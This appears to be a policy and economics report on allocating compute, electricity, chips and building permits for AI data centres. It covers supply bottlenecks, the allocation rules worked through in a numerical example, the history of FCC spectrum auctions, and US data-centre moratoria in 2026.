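# Permitting and allocating compute and energy for an AI-directed economy

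## What is being shared out, and why is it scarce?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips in data centres, which provide electricity, cooling and a network connection. The resulting computing capacity is called compute. Companies now want more compute than chip factories can supply, and more electricity for it than many power grids can deliver, so someone has to decide who gets the chips, the power and the right to build. Different organisations make these decisions. An American project may depend on a county for its site, a utility for its grid connection, a German or Japanese manufacturer for the delivery date of a turbine, a Korean manufacturer for memory chips, and a lender for money.

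An AI-directed economy would put more strain on this arrangement. In such an economy, which does not exist yet, AI systems would do most of the planning and management of physical production, first through human workers and later through robots. Planning offices and grid operators could then receive proposals to build far faster than their staff have ever had to handle them.

### What a gigawatt is

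Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a site draws electricity. Energy, measured in watt-hours, is the total it draws over time. A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) and a large AI site draws more than 100 MW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). The biggest sites now reach a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, which is the output of a large nuclear power plant. Quartz (2026) counted five such sites due to open in 2026.

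The research group Epoch AI models a data centre with 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment that runs at 71% of capacity on average. Cooling and other overheads add 14% to the equipment's electricity use, bringing the total to about 7.1 terawatt-hours (TWh, millions of megawatt-hours) a year. At Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs roughly $590 million, or about 7% of the centre's total yearly cost of $8.5 billion. A developer could pay double for electricity without much damage to the business, so high power prices do little to limit demand from this kind of customer.

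Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and the IEA, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3%. Grid operators, though, worry mainly about power, the rate at which electricity is used, rather than annual totals. A grid has to produce almost exactly what its customers draw at every instant, and it can store only a little. It therefore needs enough plants and wires for the highest hour of the year, often on a hot summer afternoon, even if some stand idle the rest of the time. Goldman Sachs expects data centres to account for 8.5% of the American summer peak in 2027, up from 4.1% in 2025, according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). In the states and cities where data centres cluster, they already use 20 to 30% of all electricity.

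A sudden drop in demand upsets the balance too. On July 22, 2026, a fault on one power line in northern Virginia caused data centres drawing 3.8 GW to disconnect themselves at once. Voltage and frequency swung across the territory of PJM, the largest US grid operator, which took nine minutes to bring the balance between supply and demand back within its limits.

How many chips does a gigawatt run? Epoch AI has estimated the overheads at peak load for Nvidia's GB200 systems, and the conversion takes four steps if the gigawatt covers the whole site:

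1. Divide 1,000 MW by 1.4 to remove cooling, lighting and electrical losses. That leaves 714 MW for computing equipment.
2. Divide by 1.14 to remove network switches and other equipment outside the servers, which leaves 627 MW.
3. Divide by 1.53 to remove everything inside the servers other than the AI chips. About 410 MW remains.
4. Divide by 1.2 kilowatts, Nvidia's power rating for each chip. The answer is about 340,000 chips.

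If the gigawatt covers only the computing equipment, as in the cost model above, the first step is unnecessary and the count rises to about 480,000. Analysts often convert such counts into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak performance of an older Nvidia chip, the H100. A GB200 chip is about two and a half times as fast, so 340,000 of them equal about 850,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. These numbers are approximate. Cooling systems differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two, and newer chips draw more power each, so a gigawatt powers fewer of them but supports more computation.

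### From idea to operation

A company that wants to open a gigawatt data centre in the United States needs all of the following and will pursue most of them at the same time.

Land is the easiest to obtain, since an owner can sell or lease it and a sale can close in months. Cities and counties usually decide whether a developer may build there, and states add environmental permits. There is no typical wait for permission, partly because it may be refused. By August 2026 at least 81 cities and counties had moratoria on data centres, according to a National League of Cities database that Utility Dive describes. Pennsylvania now starts its review early for developers who commit to bringing new power supplies and paying their own grid costs. Developers who refuse must get every local permit before the state starts its review, and one campaigner there spoke of five years in the permitting process.

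Interconnection comes next, meaning the studies, contracts and construction that connect a customer to the grid. The local utility and the regional grid operator control it. State regulators oversee retail supply, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission. Engineers have to check whether the existing wires can carry the new load and what upgrades it requires. The IEA, in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), puts the wait at five to ten years in many jurisdictions. If the project needs a new transmission line, that alone takes four to eight years in advanced economies, by the IEA's estimate.

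A grid connection also needs power plants to supply it. Most developers who need power quickly look to natural gas, and three companies dominate the market for gas turbines: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. American buyers now wait six years on average, according to a Wood Mackenzie analyst cited in Reuters's *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines*. Worldwide orders exceed 100 GW, while factories can make 60 to 70 GW a year. *Yapay zekanın enerji yarışı türbine takıldı* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, reports that GE Vernova ended the second quarter of 2026 with 116 GW of orders and reservations and makes about 20 GW a year. At that rate, its backlog is nearly six years of work. Developers who generate power on site instead of using the grid need even more of this equipment. The IEA finds that on-site gas plants need 30 to 70% more capacity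 than demand to run reliably through breakdowns and maintenance, so supplying a gigawatt would take 1.3 to 1.7 GW of plant.

Transformers change the voltage of electricity as it moves from the power plant to the transmission line and then to the building. Their manufacturers control who gets them by selling places on the production line. The IEA puts the average wait at two to three years. The wait for high-capacity units can reach four years, according to PwC analysts cited by pv magazine in *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

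Data centers also need chips. Chip designers such as Nvidia choose which customers to serve first, and governments restrict exports to some countries. But since late 2025 the tightest constraint on AI servers has been memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and a leading system in 2027 will contain several times as much of it as one did in 2023. The main suppliers are Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks shrank from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that production can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027.

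A buyer without a contract may wait a long time. By October 2026, Micron had committed more than 75% of its planned output for fiscal 2027, The Tribune reported in *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*. SK Hynix had sold over half of its planned 2027 and 2028 capacity through long-term deals, according to Root.cz in *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

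All of this requires finance. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt including its equipment, so the gigawatt site costs $40 to $50 billion. Leading cloud and AI infrastructure companies announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, 75% more than the year before and more than the entire US energy sector invests in a year. Until recently they paid from their own earnings, but now they also depend on lenders. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Finance has no standard waiting time. A rich company can commit the money in weeks, and a weaker one can lose access to funding just as fast if investors' confidence falls.

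Data centres vary in how long they take to build. One can be running two to three years after the decision to build it, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, while xAI aimed to bring Colossus 2 to gigawatt scale in 12 months. Sergio Cruzes, an engineer at the network company Ciena, reasonably concludes in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) that capital alone does not determine where AI gets built.

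### What money can and cannot fix

Buyers with money can still get some generating equipment quickly, including refurbished gas turbines, converted jet engines and gas engines. Refurbished turbines sell for about $1.3 million per MW, against $2 million to $2.5 million for new ones. In April the AI infrastructure company Crusoe ordered 13 jet-derived turbines with a combined capacity of 650 MW. But these options help only a little. Noor Qureshi of Enverus Intelligence Research told Reuters that the second-hand market has too little surplus to offset much of the delay, and old machines may come with unclear maintenance records and limited life left.

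More often, buyers pay for a better place in the line. pv magazine reports that some developers pay a premium for transformer production slots before they have settled on a site. Large cloud companies sign five-year memory contracts. This ends the shortage for the buyer but makes it worse for everybody else. Rural electric cooperatives bid against data centres for turbines, and makers of phones and personal computers compete for the remaining memory. To a single company, this spending looks the same as spending that adds capacity, but a government that wants more total capacity should care a great deal about the difference.

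Adding supply takes years at almost any price. A new chip factory needs about two years to start production, and a $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not open until 2030. Hitachi Energy's new transformer plant in Virginia should start operating in 2028. The investment bank Jefferies expects turbine factories to reach 87 GW a year in 2028, against demand of 129 GW. Turbine makers also lack specialised metals and people trained in precision casting and repair, according to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report that The Vanguard USA summarised in *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. Even the maximum allowed price may attract little new supply. PJM's latest capacity auction, which pays power plants in advance to be available in a future year, hit its price cap and attracted only 525 MW of new supply, Dünya notes.

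The expected end of the memory shortage keeps moving later. In April 2026, the IEA expected it to end in late 2027 at the earliest. By October, SK Hynix was predicting that it would last until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026), and Samsung also expected years of shortage (Wang, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, 2026). Sellers gain from such forecasts because worried customers sign long contracts. But those customers have good information of their own and are still signing.

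The case for a transformer shortage is more disputable. Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply of power transformers fell 30% short of demand in 2025. Some brokers argue in POWER's *Transformers in 2026* that there is no real shortage and that utilities buy badly. Brokers have equipment to sell, so they are not neutral, and their claim is hard to reconcile with a 77% rise in unit prices since 2019. But they may be partly right. If developers reserve slots for sites they never build, the order book overstates actual need.

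Grid queues have the same problem on a larger scale. In Texas, requests to connect large loads (single customers that draw a lot of power, mostly data centres) rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to about 474 GW in August 2026. The state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Some of the requests are duplicates and some are speculative, and judging by the memory figures, these must make up much of the queue. With Epoch AI's overheads, the data centres in the queue would need more than ten years of the world's output of AI servers at the 25 GW rate.

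Goldman Sachs's forecast is more cautious but also close to the limit. The bank expects US data-centre demand to rise from 41 GW in 2026 to 66 GW in 2027. If AI servers filled all of that increase, American sites would take nearly two-thirds of the world's output for the year. This is possible, but it would leave little slack for the rest of the world. The IEA has kept its 2030 forecast almost unchanged since 2025 because, although investment has boomed, bottlenecks make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. It sees room for demand to go higher after 2030, as new factories open.

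### Four decisions under one name

"Who decides?" is therefore several questions, and different people answer them.

One question is whether to build at all. When Alberta received requests for 16 GW, more than the Canadian province's peak demand, its grid operator capped new connections at 1.2 GW for the time being. Another question is where to build. Pennsylvania's new conditions require new generation in the same local grid zone as the data centre. Private contracts often determine who gets the capacity, as when Micron promises its output to 26 strategic customers. The last question is who pays. In Wisconsin, Microsoft is contesting the terms on which the transmission company ATC would serve its planned data centres. Microsoft argues that the terms could leave retail customers with part of the bill and make large customers pay twice, while ATC maintains that they protect other ratepayers.

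Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A county can approve a site that the utility cannot serve for another eight years, and a memory maker can promise its chips to a company whose site the county then rejects.

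## By what rules can scarce capacity be shared out?

Suppose a grid has 1,000 MW of spare capacity and five applicants request a total of 2,100 MW. A, B, C and D are companies that applied in that order. E, which applied last, is a public body, such as a group of hospitals with its own computing centre. Each applicant knows roughly how much it would gain from one megawatt for a year (a MW-year), but the authority allocating the capacity does not. The table shows the requests, these values, and the megawatts each applicant would get under different rules.

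| | A | B | C | D | E | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request (MW) | 600 | 400 | 500 | 500 | 100 | |
| Worth per MW-year | $100,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | |
| First come, first served | 600 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $160m |
| Auction | 0 | 400 | 500 | 100 | 0 | $265m |
| Auction after a reserve for E | 0 | 400 | 500 | 0 | 100 | $255m |
| E first, then the queue | 600 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 100 | $140m |
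| Lottery (average of all draws) | 280 | 197 | 238 | 238 | 47 | $187m |
| Proportional cut | 286 | 190 | 238 | 238 | 48 | $186m |

### The rules and how applicants game them

First come, first served is cheap to run and leaves officials little room for favouritism. Here it gives most of the power to A, which has nearly the worst use for it. It also encourages people to apply early and ask for too much, since a place in the queue is valuable even to an applicant with no site or customer. One would expect such a rule to produce a flood of requests like the one in Texas.

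Under first ready, first served, an applicant must first show that it has land, permits or money. If A had no land, B, C and D would move up the queue and the total would reach $265m, the most that 1,000 MW can yield in this example. That result would be luck, because a readiness test removes applicants who are not serious but passes serious applicants with a poor use for the power. Applicants can also technically pass the test cheaply, for instance by buying an option on a field instead of the field itself. Requiring large deposits makes this harder, but it also makes it harder for small applicants to apply.

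In an auction, the authority accepts the highest bids per megawatt until the capacity runs out. C and B get everything they want and D gets the last 100 MW. If every winner pays the lowest accepted bid, $150,000, the authority collects $150m a year. But D may have no use for a fifth of a campus. An authority that made only whole awards would skip D, whose full request no longer fits, and accept E, for a total of $255m. Bidders can game an auction by colluding, or by bidding high and defaulting if the market turns against them.

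Setting aside 100 MW for E before the auction also gives $255m. The reserve costs $10m because it moves 100 MW from D to E, which values them at a third as much. But the reserve is a gain if E's $50,000 reflects a small budget and the hospitals' computing is worth more than $150,000 per MW-year to the public.

A lottery ignores value, yet on average it does better than the queue here because the queue happened to start with A. It is quick, and hard to corrupt if the draw is honest. Applicants can game it by applying many times under different names.

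Officials can instead judge applicants on merit, by the jobs, clean power or public benefit they would provide. The table has no row for this method because the result depends on the officials' judgment. Officials could do better than the auction if they recognised benefits that bids leave out. But applicants respond by hiring people who write good applications, by lobbying, and by promising things that nobody will check later.

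Priority classes rank users by type, as governments have done when allocating materials in wartime. They still need a second rule for everyone outside the top class. Putting E first and leaving the others in queue order yields only $140m, the worst result in the table. Applicants game the rule by getting into a higher class.

*Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proposes priority classes for AI workloads. When compute, electricity or water is short, data centres would put public-interest, scientific, accessibility, climate-related and reliability-critical work ahead of speculative uses and products designed to maximise engagement. The paper argues that companies otherwise turn each efficiency gain into more growth, so somebody has to ask which uses deserve the capacity. Workloads would be hard to classify, because one model may serve a hospital and an advertising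 agency in the same minute, and operators have an incentive to label their jobs as science. The paper also calls for companies to disclose how much computing each product feature uses. This would help a regulator rank features, but not distinguish a medical question from an idle one.

A proportional cut gives every applicant the same share of its request, 48% in this case. The rule is politically easy because everyone gets something. However, the table makes it look better than it is by assuming that half a data centre is worth half as much as a whole one. The rule also gives applicants an obvious reason to ask for more. If D doubled its request to 1,000 MW, it would get 385 MW instead of 238.

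Tradable caps fix the total and let holders sell their rights. Suppose the queue has given 600 MW to A and 400 MW to B. A can sell 500 MW to C and 100 MW to D, which both value the power more, and the result is the same allocation the auction would have produced. A keeps the proceeds because it applied first. Companies therefore shift their gaming to the initial allocation, especially under grandfathering, where they can inflate their holdings beforehand to receive more. Capacity permits under a national cap on compute would have the same problem.

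### When the highest bidder has a worse use

The auction's good result depends on A bidding only what the power is worth to it in use. Suppose A already sells AI services to most of the customers the other companies hope to win. Each megawatt A buys is one its rivals cannot use, and keeping them out is worth another $250,000 per MW-year to A. In an auction with no reserve for E, A now bids $350,000 and takes 600 MW. C gets the remaining 400 MW and B gets nothing. The value in use is $60m for A and $120m for C, or $180m in total, compared with $265m before.

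The lowest accepted bid is now C's $300,000, so the auction raises $300m instead of $150m. A pays $180m for power worth $60m to it in use, but it also gains $150m from weaker competition, so it comes out $30m ahead. An authority that judged its auction by revenue would think it had done very well. The fall in value understates the damage, because A's customers, lacking alternatives, will also pay more.

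Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) summarises their argument that a monopolist that is bad at research can still have reason to outspend better rivals and patent first. Norbäck et al. (2020) credit them with showing that a company may even patent something it never intends to use. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* points out that the result assumes research spending reliably produces the invention. That kind of certainty is easier to justify for an existing substation than for research, because the winner knows what it is getting.

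Salant objects that the argument works only if nobody can resell the patent. With resale, the more efficient newcomer always wins the race, because it can sell to the incumbent afterwards. But one of the two then buys out the other, so the market still ends up with a monopoly. Resale of power could likewise get the megawatts to a better user without giving customers more choice.

The best evidence on whether incumbents bid to keep competitors out comes from sales of radio frequencies by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses their use in the United States. Cramton, Skrzypacz and Wilson (2007), in *The 700 MHz Spectrum Auction*, describe an incumbent's bid as the licence's economic value plus a "foreclosure value", the profit the incumbent would lose if a newcomer won. In January 2001 the FCC offered three licences for New York City, where Verizon and AT&T already had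 frequencies and their competitor Cingular had none. Verizon bought two and AT&T one, at over $2 billion each. Cramton and colleagues find such outcomes hard to explain unless the incumbents wanted to exclude competitors, but companies with many customers in New York also had an ordinary reason to want more capacity there. The US Department of Justice (2014) told the FCC that foreclosure was "not merely theoretical" and was more likely where a few companies earned high margins and depended on a scarce input.

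That description fits AI fairly well. Electricity is also a small part of a data centre's costs, so a large company could overpay for a good deal of it. Intent is a poor test because outsiders cannot tell whether a company is buying power to grow or to starve a rival. Authorities can limit holdings instead. If a cap counted what A already had and A had reached it, A could not bid and the total would return to $265m. Authorities can also reserve some of the capacity for smaller competitors, as the FCC did in a later auction with the support of the Department of Justice (2015). Both methods can keep capacity from its best use when the incumbent is the one who has it.

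### Should the authority set a price or an amount?

So far the 1,000 MW has been a given. Often an authority must also decide how much load to allow, and it can do so by fixing the amount or by charging for each megawatt and letting developers respond. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when each is better. With full information they give the same result, because for every amount there is a price that produces it. They differ when the authority is unsure of the costs. His formula is

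Δ = σ²B″ / 2(C″)² + σ² / 2C″

where:

- Δ is the expected advantage of setting a price over setting an amount. If it is negative, the authority should set the amount.
- σ² is the variance of marginal cost, meaning how wrong the authority may be about the cost of one more unit.
- B″ is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes as the amount grows. It is negative, because extra units bring less and less.
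- C″ is the rate at which the cost of one more unit rises. It is positive.

Weitzman treats whatever the authority wants as a good, so he counts clean air instead of pollution. On a crowded grid, the good is the megawatts that developers give up. The benefit is avoiding harm such as blackouts, and the cost is the business that developers lose.

Suppose the authority's estimate of the cost of giving up a megawatt is typically off by $50,000 per MW-year (σ), and each megawatt given up raises the cost of giving up the next by $100 (C″). A charge would then typically miss the intended restraint by σ/C″, or 500 MW. If the benefit of another megawatt of restraint falls by only $20 with each one, that miss does little harm, and a charge is better than a fixed amount by $10m a year. If the benefit falls by $400, a fixed amount is better by $37.5m a year.

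The sign of Δ depends on whether costs or benefits curve more sharply. Fixing amounts suits a grid near its physical limit, where a small overshoot can do great harm. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Setting a price for flights would be foolish because it would leave the number of planes uncertain. A charge is better suited to fuel use and carbon emissions, which do their damage more gradually.

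He makes a similar argument about factory inputs that must arrive together. If ball bearings run short, everything meant to be combined with them sits idle, and the loss far exceeds the price of the bearings. A shortage of electrical transformers would have the same effect on an AI build-out.

Prices have an advantage when there are many producers, because low-cost producers respond more than high-cost ones without the authority having to know which is which. This advantage shrinks when all the producers' costs move together. Data-centre developers buy the same chips and serve the same demand, so I expect the advantage to be smaller for them than for an ordinary mix of factories.

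An auction of a fixed 1,000 MW keeps the total certain and lets bids decide who gets the capacity. Trading does the same, but not everywhere. Williams shows in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* that non-tradable allotments can work better than tradable ones when the goods are imperfect substitutes. For example, a megawatt in Virginia can't replace one in Ohio if no line can carry power between them.

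### Need and the ability to pay

In 1977 Weitzman took up the problem that E poses, in which a low bid may reflect a small budget. Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity...*, compares a market price with equal rations for everyone. His measure of success is how close each person comes to what they would buy if all incomes were equal. The advantage of the price system is

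δ = 2V(ε) − σ²

Here V(ε) is the variance of demand among people with the same income, which he takes as the measure of differing needs, and σ² is now the variance of demand across the whole population at the market price. The price system does better than rations when differences in need account for more than half of the variation in what people buy, and worse when income does.

Equal rations of compute would suit twenty university laboratories with similar research needs and very unequal budgets. They would suit companies less well, because companies' needs differ widely. A company with a profitable plan can also usually borrow to carry it out, so its bid depends more on the plan's expected profit than on how much cash the company has.

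Weitzman limited this argument to goods whose fair distribution society values in itself, such as medical care and basic food. It leaves out who receives the money that buyers pay, which he warned might be the most important consideration of all. In the example, a grant of $15m, a tenth of the receipts, would let E win its 100 MW in the open auction. That would have the same effect as the reserve and make its cost visible. But Weitzman observed that governments almost never pay such compensation, and if this one would not, the reserve is the safer choice for E.

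### How the United States came to auction the airwaves

The US government has used hearings, lotteries and auctions to allocate radio spectrum, a scarce resource. For decades the FCC held comparative hearings, in which applicants for the same licence argued over who would serve the public best. The FCC later explained that one of the criteria was based on a presumption that a station would give better service if its owners helped run it day to day.

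*Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (Fraser Institute, 2023) quotes a 1959 passage in which the economist Ronald Coase asked why officials rather than prices should decide whether a frequency went to the police, a taxi service or an oil company. Coase separated two questions that regulators had treated as one: what a frequency may be used for and who may use it. A government could control the use and still sell the licence. Broadcasters were already buying and selling stations along with their licences, so the claim that nobody could define such rights well enough to sell them was plainly wrong.

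Officials were not receptive. When Coase testified, a commissioner first asked, "Tell us, Professor, is this all a big joke?" In *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011) think politicians resisted because hearings gave them influence over broadcasters. They cite Lyndon Johnson, who as a congressman cultivated the FCC's chairman and staff while his wife bought underpriced stations.

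Congress allowed lotteries in 1981, and the FCC used them for mobile telephone licences. In *Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello Dissenting in Part* (1984), Quello complained that his colleagues were ignoring significant differences between the applicants. Applicants had to look like real telephone companies, so consultants sold them engineering plans, and hundreds of thousands of applications arrived for 1,468 licences. A warehouse holding the paperwork collapsed. Hazlett and colleagues put the waste at $500 million to $1 billion. The winners sold their licences to companies that could use them, but assembling national networks out of small pieces took years. Brokers earned an estimated $190 million in 1991 alone.

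Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first in July 1994. By the end of 2008 it had sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion. In 1997 the FCC told Congress that auctions took 233 days from application to award, compared with 720 for hearings and 412 for lotteries, according to Gregson's *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The FCC was asking for more powers at the time, but the Congressional Budget Office, which had no such stake, also judged auctions faster, cheaper and more efficient than the alternatives.

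Auctions get some credit that belongs to other changes made at the same time. Revenue per minute of mobile calls fell from over 50 cents before the large 1995 spectrum auction to 6.4 cents in 2007. But that auction also released new frequencies and ended a system with only two mobile companies in each area. Those changes would have lowered prices however the FCC had chosen the winners.

Bidders found ways to game the auctions too. Some used the last digits of a bid to signal which licence they wanted, so that $36,000,326 meant licence 326. Others punished rivals by bidding up the licences those rivals wanted. The FCC restricted bid amounts and, from 2008, hid bidders' identities.

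The FCC's attempt to help small companies went badly. In 1996 it gave them a 40% bidding credit and let them pay over ten years at an interest rate well below what they would have paid elsewhere. Even after subtracting the credit, winning bids were more than twice the previous year's level. A winner could make its first payments, wait to see what the licence was worth, and declare bankruptcy if it was worth too little, as several did. In later sales, the FCC asked for full payment instead of instalments.

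### What carries over to sites and megawatts

The lesson about payment applies most directly. An authority that lets developers reserve megawatts now and pay later gives them the same free option, and should expect the same inflated demand. Exemptions also carry over. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (Kwerel and Strack, 2001) lists public safety radio and non-commercial educational broadcasting among the licences that Congress kept out of auctions. These exemptions depend largely on who the user is, which is easier to verify than the purpose of each computing job.

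The two were FCC staff defending their agency's method, but they rightly point out that a regulator can attach the same obligations to an auctioned licence as to one awarded in a hearing. A grid operator could likewise auction a connection on condition that the winner reduces its demand in a shortage, and bidders would offer less as a result.

Resale will probably work less well for power. Kwerel and Strack warn that even with radio licences, one owner can hold out against a buyer who needs many of them. A right to draw 500 MW at one substation is useful only to someone who can build nearby, and there may be no such buyer. Mistakes in the first award will therefore last longer, so getting that award right matters more.

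Spectrum bidders also needed sets of neighbouring licences, so Hazlett and colleagues want the FCC to accept bids on whole sets. Data-centre developers face a harder problem because no single authority controls everything they need. A grid auction could accept bids that lapse if the county refuses permission, but a developer might then use a refusal to get out of a bad bid cheaply.

Auctioning sites is more doubtful, because a high bid does nothing to reduce noise or water use next door. Coase argued more broadly that people can bargain over harmful effects once it is clear who has which rights, which suggests that the developer should pay the neighbours. That works when there are only a few neighbours, but when there are several thousand, each can hold out for more, so somebody has to decide on their behalf.

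## Who decides whether a data centre may be built on a site in the United States?

A county board or city council most often decides whether a data centre may be built on a site in the United States. The states hold the power to regulate land use and have passed much of it down to local governments. The federal government controls its own land and a limited set of permits.

### Zoning, permits and federal land

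A zoning code divides land into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. If data centres are on the list, a developer may build "by right", and officials only check the plans against the code. Otherwise, the developer needs a rezoning or a special permit, which usually means public hearings and a vote. Which process applies can depend on how an older code classifies data centres. Aurora, Illinois, had no category for them and for years treated them as warehouses, so officials approved them without a hearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026).

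Local governments have only the powers their state gives them. In Texas, cities can zone land but counties generally cannot. A state legislature can also take a power back, which lawyers call preemption.

States keep other decisions for themselves. State environmental agencies issue most air and water permits, including many that federal law requires, because Congress lets states run the federal programmes. A large data centre with diesel backup generators or its own gas turbines normally needs an air permit. Many states also have siting boards for power plants, some of which can override local zoning. In Ohio, for example, a town cannot block a large gas plant that the state's Power Siting Board has approved, but it may be able to refuse a data centre next to the plant.

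Federal agencies become involved when a project needs their permission, land or money. A developer who wants to fill a wetland usually needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and one who wants to build on federal land needs a lease. Either request can trigger the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires the agency to study the environmental effects before deciding. The Act does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on how much to study. A privately funded data centre on private land without wetlands may need no federal permission to build.

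A federal agency can speed up or refuse its own permits and lease its own land, but it cannot rezone private land or overrule a county that has refused a project. On federal land, federal law usually overrides county zoning, but state environmental law may still apply. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a private company mining in a national forest.

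Congress could give federal agencies more power over where data centres are built. It already allows builders of interstate gas pipelines to take land over local objections, and it limits towns' reasons for refusing mobile phone masts. It has passed nothing similar for data centres. In December 2025 President Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding many state AI laws, but he told them to leave state rules on data-centre infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reforms.

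### New York's pause and the governors who followed

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order 62, the first statewide moratorium on new data centres. The legislature had passed a broader bill on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Hochul neither signed nor vetoed it. National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* reports that one of her staff called the bill complicated and the order the fastest way to act while talks continued. The law firm DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) compares the order with the bill, and they differ on most points that matter to a developer.

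| | Executive Order 62 | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Permits affected | Discretionary permits from the state environmental agency | Certain permits for large data centres |
| Length | Until the state completes an environmental study, which Hochul expects to take about a year | One year |
| Projects spared | Those with a complete application before July 14 | Those already under construction when the law takes effect |
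| Other rules | Agencies study grid costs and write guidance on community benefits | Separate electricity and water rates, rules on renewable energy and labour, public hearings, programmes for host communities |

Both measures exempt facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, which makes them a mild form of priority class. The order has a large gap because it doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can go ahead. It also has no fixed deadline, which gives officials little reason to hurry the study. On December 2 the bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk and lawmakers were rallying for it, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

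Maine nearly acted first. In April its legislature voted to freeze large new data centres until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24. Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) reports that she objected because the bill would cost jobs at a project already under way. Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* adds that she also objected to the lack of an exemption for that project. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) found that by mid-July lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, but only Maine's and New York's had reached a governor.

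Governors have moved faster by using the permits their own agencies control. On September 8 Tina Kotek of Oregon stopped new deals for data centres on state-owned land. Her office said at the time that the state lacked authority for a statewide moratorium, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). A month later she told environmental regulators to issue no air or water permits for new or expanding data centres until July 2027. Most large projects need these permits even on private land, so the effect was much the same as a statewide moratorium. Amazon objected that she had not consulted the affected workers, businesses and towns, KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reports. The September order also led the state transport department to put 20 permit applications for fibre-optic cable on hold, according to D'Attaray's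 *Oregon Governor’s New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects* (2026).

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new grid connections in August, and on September 21 he told the state environmental agency to stop approving data centre permits too. Campaigners noticed in October that some construction permits were still going through. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The pause was meant to last until the grid operator published an audit, but the agency resumed normal reviews before then, in mid-November, two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for re-election. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion project.

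More pauses are likely in January. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott, has promised a new pause in Texas until the legislature passes stricter rules. In New Mexico, Governor-elect Deb Haaland has pledged to stop large new projects on her first day, and lawmakers are considering an 18-month moratorium. One of the moratorium's sponsors told KRWG that colleagues had called the idea "dead on arrival" in July (*New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*, 2026).

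### Local pauses and the lawsuits against them

By August, most states had at least one city or county with a pause on new data centres. Local officials mostly wanted time to write standards, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). In Colorado, at least 18 cities and towns have adopted a pause, the state's municipal league told CPR (*Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers*, 2026). Developers find local pauses harder to deal with than a single state law because they have to lobby hundreds of councils and follow different rules in each place.

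Developers have instead gone to court, with some success. Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, and a developer sued it for $100 million, arguing that a county without zoning power could not impose one. Two weeks after adopting the moratorium, the commissioners repealed it and replaced it with a checklist for developers. The company dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to a law firm's alert on Mondaq. Few small counties would risk a claim of that size, even if they expected to win.

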